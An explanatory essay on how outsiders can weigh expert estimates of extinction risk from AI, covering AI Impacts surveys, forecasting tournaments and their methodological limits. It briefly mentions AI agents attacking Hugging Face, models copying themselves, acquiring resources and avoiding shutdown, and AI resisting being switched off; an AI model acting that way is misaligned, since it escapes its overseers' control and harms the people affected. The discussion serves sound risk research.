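Goldman advised outsiders to find out how many experts take each side. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has done most of this counting on AI risk. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines after the 2023 survey reported that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The 5% figure is accurate, but the survey question covered more than extinction, and many researchers gave very different numbers.

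### The surveys of conference authors

For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 people, but 1,607 emails bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded in October 2023, including Yoshua Bengio. Respondents could take $50 or have a similar sum donated to charity.

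To keep the survey short, Grace and her co-authors gave each person a random selection of the questions. Nearly everyone received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed only in the cause or the deadline.

| Cause and deadline in the 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
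| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

Almost all of them also answered a separate question, in which they had to assume that human-level AI would one day exist and divide 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. For outcomes as bad as human extinction, the median was again 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcomes. Dividing AI researchers into optimists and doomsayers therefore misdescribes a large share of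 them.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the question about future AI advances with no deadline, the median estimate rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered across all three wordings, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Because the survey took place in December 2024, the answers can't reflect researchers' reactions to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 or to any other recent event.

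The surveys probably also underrepresent scientists at the leading AI companies, who see new systems first and, as Bengio argues, notice risks early. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few of these researchers because their companies publish less and less at the venues it drew names from.

Interviews fill some of this gap. The nonprofit Palisade Research has released videos of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which SMARTmania describes in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. But Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, many of them work on safety teams, and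 Palisade says they are not representative. The videos show that some people inside the companies hold such opinions, but not how common those opinions are.

### What a median hides

The median is the answer of the person in the middle when everyone lines up from least to most worried. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%

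The ten answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.3%, almost exactly the results for the broadest question in 2023. Without the two highest answers, the mean would drop to 5.4% but the median only to 3.5%. A few extreme answers therefore hardly affect the median, so it also doesn't show that two of the ten people think a catastrophe is about as likely as not and two others rule it out.

AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania quotes quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for December 2024. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more, with answers as high as 100%. An outsider who takes 10% to be the field's view would miss this disagreement. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

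Three quarters of the respondents put the chance of extinction at 1% or more, which is a high probability for the end of humanity, so they agree much more about whether there is a serious risk than about its size. One of Hanania's readers commented that a 2% and a 17% chance call for very similar policies, since in either case the sensible response is to try to make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller. This is a persuasive argument for doing something, but a weaker one for measures with serious downsides, such as stopping AI development, where the size of the risk matters a great deal.

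The median can also exaggerate change. It doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and December 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, so researchers' fear of extinction did not double. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% once more than half of respondents say 10% or higher. In December 2024, 51% did. For the question worded in terms of loss of control, that share had already passed half in 2023, so the median was already 10% that year.

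The stability of the extinction answers is more surprising over a longer period. The mean for the question about future AI advances was 15.7% in 2022 and has risen by less than three percentage points since. Over the same two years, the date by which researchers expect human-level AI moved 18 years earlier. If they thought that time to prepare made a large difference to the danger, their extinction estimates should have risen noticeably. Perhaps they think preparation matters little, or perhaps they don't base one answer on the other.

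### How wording moves the answers

The dates themselves depend heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when human-level AI, which can do every task, would be possible, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Both groups were supposed to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to fill every occupation at the same time or very soon afterwards. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance:

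| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and her co-authors do not know why the gap is so wide, but they suggest possible causes. Only the people who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who forecast occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

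Respondents' forecasts for the same milestone depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, those asked for the year in which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away on average. Others gave a probability for each of several future years, and their answers implied 34 years. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and her co-authors gave them equal weight to produce the published date of 2047.

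The extinction answers contain a similar inconsistency. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways together. Yet the question about loss of control produced a higher median (10% against 5%) and a higher mean (19.4% against 16.2%). The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the medians in 2022 were also 10% and 5%. Each person saw only one wording, but random groups of people with settled opinions would not differ in this way. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

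Respondents gave lower probabilities for extremely bad outcomes when they had to consider good ones at the same time. When they divided 100% among all the possible outcomes, their mean for the extremely bad ones was 9%. Almost the same group gave means between 14% and 19% when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment.

These effects change the answers by a factor of about two, but the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and his colleagues found a far larger one in 2023. They gave a group of college graduates the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who had answered in the usual way. If AI researchers are equally suggestible, they could answer 5% while believing the risk is tiny.

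Grace doubts this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote in October 2025 to answer critics of the surveys. She argues that someone who believed the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and those answers can't all be failed attempts to express a tiny number. And if people lowered their estimates whenever they thought about other rare events, those who had thought most about AI risk should have the lowest estimates, but theirs are similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher. Her arguments make it unlikely that the typical researcher means one in a million, but they don't show that 5% is more accurate than 2% or 10%. Trying the lightning examples on AI researchers would directly test how suggestible they are.

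Grace concedes a different problem with the questions, which combine extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment. Nobody knows how much of the 5% belongs to each. Some respondents commented that they had catastrophes other than extinction in mind, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. Christiano's case of a few powerless survivors would also count in the survey. The median researcher therefore gives literal extinction a lower probability than the headlines suggested, and one far below Hubinger's figure for the next ten years alone.

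### The people who did not answer

Five in six of the researchers who received the 2023 survey did not answer it. In January 2024 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that many of them never opened the survey because they were not worried about AI. The commenter thought their answers would have made the results less alarming.

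The median of 5% is less secure than the size of the survey suggests, because a difference in response rates could have produced it. On the question about good and bad outcomes, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If researchers who hold this view were twice as likely to reply as those who don't (about 21% against 11%), then only about 41% of all the researchers hold it, and the true median is below 5%. If they were just 1.4 times as likely to reply, the true share would be slightly under half. It would still be remarkable if four in ten AI researchers saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction.

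In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to think the real bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The survey did not mention extinction before the third page, and only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median would have stayed at 5%. AI Impacts' ties to the AI safety community might have attracted some people and repelled others. But when Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations, the response rate did not change systematically.

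She agrees that AI safety researchers were probably keener than others to take part. But only 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so not many of them can have been safety researchers. Her best evidence comes from the respondents who had given the subject little or no thought and had talked about it a few times at most. They are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI, and their median was also 5%.

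This rules out the theory that a crowd of activists produced the result, but researchers who find the whole subject silly may still have stayed away. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to explain why, and twelve did. Two said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks getting attention at the expense of present problems. Twelve people out of many thousands are too few to support any estimate. Grace suggests that a future survey could pay some people much more than $50 and check whether the additional respondents hold different views, which would be a much better test than arguing about who is likely to respond.

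The known differences between groups would not all bias the results in the same direction. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People whose first degree was from Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. A survey with more of both groups might have had a similar median. The response rate was not unusually low. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues used similar methods to recruit AI researchers for a larger survey in 2025, and only 4% replied.

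### Shallow answers

Grace's best reply to the worry about non-response is that people who have hardly thought about AI risk give the same median as everyone else. But this also makes it less clear how much expertise the median reflects. The survey took about 15 minutes, and the extinction question was one of many. Some respondents may also have remembered the 5% from an earlier survey. If so, they resemble the followers in Goldman's argument, and their agreement adds little evidence.

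Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. She lists the experts' inconsistency first among her survey's weaknesses, and she and her co-authors note that the respondents are experts in AI research but not, as far as they know, unusually good at forecasting. The *FAQ* gives two reasons for publishing the guesses. First, people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been reassuring but wasn't true. Second, governments have to guess too, because every decision to speed up or restrain a technology depends on some estimate of its dangers, so they might as well hear the guesses of many informed people.

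The argument about reassurance is stronger than the argument about governments because it holds even if all the forecasts are wrong. Etzioni was mistaken about his colleagues when he wrote that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. That same year, the median respondent to the first AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The argument about governments assumes that many guesses are better than one, but Lewis showed that combining guesses reduces only the errors people make independently. There is separate evidence on whether AI researchers have forecast their own field well.

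The surveys also suggest how these researchers think about AI risk when they aren't asked for a probability of extinction. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% said that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. When O'Donovan and his colleagues let AI researchers name their main worry in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought that misunderstandings of the research explained other people's fears about AI to a large extent or almost entirely.

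None of this contradicts the median of 5% or 10%, since a person can believe there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe in the distant future and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. But a researcher who had thought carefully about a 10% chance of extinction would probably mention it more often, which supports the suspicion that many of the answers are shallow.

The researchers also answered questions about parts of the extinction problem. In 2023, Grace and her co-authors asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking action to gain power, a central step in many arguments for extinction, was the only trait the median respondent considered less likely than not. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's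 argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field. But most did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

### Whether the unworried know less

Severin Field, a researcher at the University of Louisville, surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to common arguments for and against worrying. The answers formed two clusters, one from people who saw AI as a controllable tool and the other from people who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. LeCun's remark that the agents in the Hugging Face attack did what people had asked is typical of the first view.

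Of the experts Field surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The experts who knew least about such concepts were the least concerned.

Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. That makes sense if ignorance lowers concern. Researchers who have never considered why a machine might resist being switched off have not rejected the argument, so their lack of concern is poor evidence against it. On this reading, an outsider should give more weight to the experts who know the arguments, who are also more worried.

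However, the same pattern would appear if concern led people to study safety and studying it changed nobody's mind. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried by temperament, and that half of them read about AI safety, as do a tenth of the other 800. Of the 180 who read about it, 100 (56%) are worried, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 who don't. The least informed people worry least, although the reading had no effect. If this explanation is right, the experts who know the most about safety are self-selected, and their greater concern gives outsiders no additional reason to worry.

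Field questioned each person once, so his survey can't separate these explanations. Telling them apart would take an experiment in which randomly chosen researchers study the arguments and report their estimates before and afterwards. Familiarity with a term is also an imperfect measure of understanding. An engineer may have thought of instrumental convergence independently without knowing the safety community's name for it.

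The much larger AI Impacts survey suggests that the connection is weak, at least among conference authors. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who had barely thought about them. This survey measured how much people had thought about the subject, while the other measured their knowledge of concepts. Even so, if learning the arguments usually turned sceptics into pessimists, the difference in the AI Impacts data should have been larger.

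Field later helped interview 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at programming, mathematics and eventually AI development, until they could work as autonomous developers. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable of these systems for internal use, out of public view. The researchers disagreed about what would happen after agents became autonomous developers, when they had to make predictions about systems unlike those they know. The sample is too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but interviews are better than questionnaires at showing where a disagreement begins.

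### Safety leaders and small polls

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, people due to attend a Summit on Existential Security, mostly leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability given for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

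The median safety leader's estimate is thus two and a half times that of the median conference author in December 2024. If anything, the figures understate the difference, since the safety leaders' estimates cover only this century, while two of the three questions for conference authors had no deadline. But the safety leaders had also seen 14 more months of AI progress. Their typical view is also not rare among other researchers, since 26% of the conference authors gave 25% or more.

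The 59 are a small group who chose to work on this danger and to attend a meeting about it, so their average can't represent experts in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who came to an event about AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event started, their median answer to a version of the 2023 AI Impacts question (2026) was between 40% and 60%. The wording and date also differed slightly from the original survey, but the audience was probably the main reason the answer was about ten times that of AI researchers. Similarly, the safety leaders' 25% reflects both what they know and who decides to become a safety leader, and the number alone doesn't show how much is due to each.

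News organisations ran their own polls in late 2026. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 AI researchers, and the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Even with random samples, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for the Cybernews poll and 14 for the Swedish one. So a view held by 55% of participants in either poll could still be a minority view among researchers as a whole. The AI Impacts surveys have a far smaller margin of error, so their main weakness is non-response, which also affects small polls.

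Survey results about policy are also hard to compare. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, only 34% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34% preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted during the events of 2026, but the difference could also come from the questions. AI Impacts asked about global AI progress in general, and a person can want faster progress in medical AI while wanting the largest companies to stop building more powerful models. To find out whether opinion has shifted, someone would need to ask the same population the AI Impacts question again.

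## Have AI experts forecast AI better than others?

Surveys can show that AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% or 10%, but not whether they estimate it well. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence an outsider can get. In 2022, AI researchers and other people made forecasts about AI for specific dates, some of which have passed, so the researchers now have a short track record.

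### Tasks that make good forecasters

Knowing a subject doesn't make someone good at predicting it. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, such as that a country's economy would grow faster, more slowly or at about the same rate. The experts barely beat a guesser who gave every answer the same probability, and they did worse than simple rules that extended the recent trend. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from outside it. Experts who interpreted everything through one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own specialty.

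Tetlock later ran tournaments in which a small share of the volunteers, who became the first superforecasters, stayed unusually accurate from year to year. They clearly beat ordinary forecasters on questions about elections, prices and protests over the next year or two. It is unclear whether they also beat experts on the experts' own subject, according to the review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, which found little data.

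Some experts do predict well. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends on the task as well as on the expert's knowledge, psychological traits, mental skills and decision strategies. Experts do better when tasks repeat, change little, show people their errors and can be broken into parts. Such tasks tend to concern things more than human behaviour. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges have tasks like this, while psychiatrists, parole officers and stockbrokers mostly don't. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that people learn only from quick and accurate feedback, which experience can't provide unless the task is predictable.

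*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that weather forecasters' accuracy depended far more on whether they were forecasting temperature or rain and snow than on who was forecasting. The forecasters were very accurate, but only about as accurate as a linear regression, a simple statistical formula. An outsider should therefore ask whether anyone can forecast a given outcome before looking for the best forecaster.

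Extinction caused by AI meets almost none of Shanteau's conditions. It can happen only once, and nobody would survive to learn from it. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that feedback is slow across existential risk forecasting and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. AI systems also change from month to month, and the danger depends on how companies and governments behave.

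However, the extinction question can be split into parts, and one of them, forecasting AI capabilities, is much closer to the kind of task experts do well. ML researchers repeatedly train similar systems and learn within months how well each one performs. If Shanteau is right, they should have some advantage in forecasting what the next few generations of AI can do, but little or none in forecasting whether humanity would recover from a disaster.

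### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock, Karger and Josh Rosenberg run the Forecasting Research Institute, which held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams and the Institute count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants, but *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an introduction to a series of forum posts, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

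The tournament's experts worked on AI, biological risk, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them were experts. Karger calls the result a convenience sample in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The results can therefore be used to compare these experts with these superforecasters, but not to determine what AI researchers in general believe. Surveys of conference authors measure that better.

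Participants forecast in four stages. They first worked alone, then revised their forecasts in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage the Institute merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and in the last stage each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasons at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

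The Institute wanted to pay people for being accurate. For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, it set money aside and promised to pay it out under a proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest reports. The Brier score is a common example. If someone believes an event has probability p but reports q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q equals p. A person who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, she expects 0.30.

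Nobody could pay forecasters in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, so the Institute asked for each person's own estimate without payment. It then paid people for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and gave prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

Karger and his colleagues had some evidence that paying people to predict other people's forecasts improves accuracy. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and asked them short-range questions. One group received no reward for accuracy, another was paid for being right, and the third was paid for matching what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the first. But superforecasters are known to be accurate on short-range questions. If they are wrong about extinction, the same payment rewards people for predicting the mistake.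 The Institute mainly reports the unpaid estimates.

These are the median answers on AI at the end of the tournament:

| Forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |
| Year in which advanced AI arrives | 2046 | 2060 |
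| Year by which AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |

The 0.38% figure came from the superforecasters alone, although The Irish Times attributed it to superforecasters and other experts. The AI experts in the same tournament gave a figure about eight times as high.

These experts and the superforecasters both put the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts were not alarmed by every risk. The geological record provides a base rate for natural extinction, and the two groups disagreed about risks that have no such record. People who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about nuclear war and pandemics, so part of the disagreement is probably about how fragile civilisation is and has little to do with AI.

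The two groups gave dates for advanced AI that were only 14 years apart, but they disagreed widely about how it would affect economic growth and human survival. Superforecasters expected very capable AI within most people's lifetimes but thought the world would absorb it gradually and under regulation.

### Why debate changed so few minds

Discussion did not bring the tournament's experts and superforecasters close to agreement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The designers had hoped it would, with experts contributing knowledge and superforecasters contributing judgment. Before any discussion, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. Four months later, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times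 the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Even this modest convergence is hard to interpret, because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts found the exercise pointless and left, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that the dropouts distorted the final figures much, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have either. He adds that news during those months may have reassured some experts.

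Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a psychological explanation for why participants continued to disagree. Perfectly rational people who studied the same evidence for four months should have moved towards each other. Ordinary people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and have less reason to resist doing so when no result will show they were wrong. In support, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

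The first of these findings can be explained without bias. Someone who thinks the danger will come only from systems far beyond those of the 2020s should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is better evidence of bias, but a person can misjudge what others believe about AI and still be right about AI. The participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower estimates of risk, but for the same reason, this is only weak evidence against the pessimists.

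Poor discussion may also have contributed. Karger followed the conversations and found some excellent, but compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Sometimes an expert would base a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one random philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Participants who commented on the Institute's announcement also recalled poor discussions. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

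The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation by bringing together 22 people for a much more intensive discussion. It reports that the concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Karger says that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely came to understand each other's arguments, but their views hardly converged.

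The 22 participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The best one they found would, in expectation, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said their estimate of the risk would rise from about 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

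Over longer periods the two groups' forecasts were close. The sceptics thought it 90% likely, and the concerned group 88% likely, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that the next thousand years would bring an outcome such as extinction, or the loss of half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was about when the danger would arrive. These sceptics, at least, didn't think AI was safe, although superforecasters' risk estimates of a fraction of 1% could easily suggest otherwise to an outsider.

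### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the forecasts with the results. The overall picture was muddled, but experts did better on AI, the fastest-moving area. Karger had guessed a year earlier that the results might look like this.

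Four of the questions concerned tests of AI systems. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth asked when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which it did in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI on all four. These are the probabilities that they had given to what actually happened:

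| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The four results are far from independent, since the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models explains all of them. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, while treating them as a single surprise would favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between, probably nearer 3 to 1.

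The experts did better than the superforecasters, as Shanteau's account would suggest, but they didn't do well. On average, the experts assigned a probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters assigned 9.7%. The conference authors also seem to have underestimated AI progress, since their date for human-level AI moved 18 years earlier between the 2022 and December 2024 surveys.

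Another possible explanation for the experts' advantage is that specialists simply expect faster progress in whatever they study. The tournament's climate questions fit this explanation, since domain experts were more optimistic about technology than superforecasters and further from the truth. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Four related questions about AI aren't enough to tell whether the AI experts understood their field better or were lucky that it was the one that accelerated.

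Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. In a class of 100, a student that far below the middle would rank about third from the bottom. Either group would therefore probably forecast the next few years better than a reader who has no time to study AI.

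The typical participant, whether expert or superforecaster, was less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the result resembles what Tetlock found among political experts twenty years earlier. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made it slightly better than the no-change rule but not better than the trend rule.

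### From short-range accuracy to extinction

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates deserve trust. But the correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk was close to zero for every danger the Institute examined, so accuracy gave outsiders little reason to trust AI pessimists over optimists, or the reverse.

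This rules out a strong link but not a weak one. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and a person's score on a few dozen questions or fewer is a noisy measure of skill, so the measured correlation would understate any real one. The accuracy scores also combine questions about AI with questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen. People who are especially good at forecasting AI might hold distinctive views about its dangers, but too few AI questions have resolved to tell.

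Three of the forecasters whom the blogger Scott Alexander singled out for strong results in his 2023 contest gave higher estimates of catastrophe from AI than the average superforecaster, according to a commenter on the Institute's announcement. They were the group Samotsvety, the forecasting platform Metaculus and, less certainly, Peter Wildeford. The commenter conceded that this is a tiny sample that he happened to notice, and that his own estimates are high. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that good forecasters generally arrive at a figure like 0.38%.

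Waiting until 2100 won't settle which figure was right either. Suppose an outsider thinks the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the correct probability. The chance that humanity survives to 2100 is 97% under the experts' figure and 99.62% under the superforecasters'. The ratio is about 0.97, so if humanity survives, her confidence in the experts' figure should fall from 50% to 49.3%. If humanity doesn't survive, no one will be left to compare the forecasts. She would learn far less from 78 years of survival about which figure was right than she learned from one mathematics benchmark about which group understood AI progress.

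Researchers also know very little about whether people can forecast improbable events. Karger notes that most of the evidence on forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. The college graduates whose answers depended so heavily on seeing the odds of rare events gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI when they weren't shown those odds, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. When the researchers later removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest odds still on it, perhaps meaning only that the risk was very small. If superforecasters and experts use small numbers in a similar way, the difference between their forecasts means less than it appears to.

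Karger also won't assume that the truth lies between the two groups. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were obviously wrong, so the superforecasters who took part may have been more worried than most. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend four months on a tournament. Both groups could also be wrong in the same direction, as they were about AI benchmarks.

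### The panel of 2026

The tournament's estimates predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute now collects estimates through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it launched in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the survey the Institute ran between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

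The survey didn't ask for a single estimate of catastrophe. Instead, participants had to imagine two worlds. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. For each world, they estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert answered:

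| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

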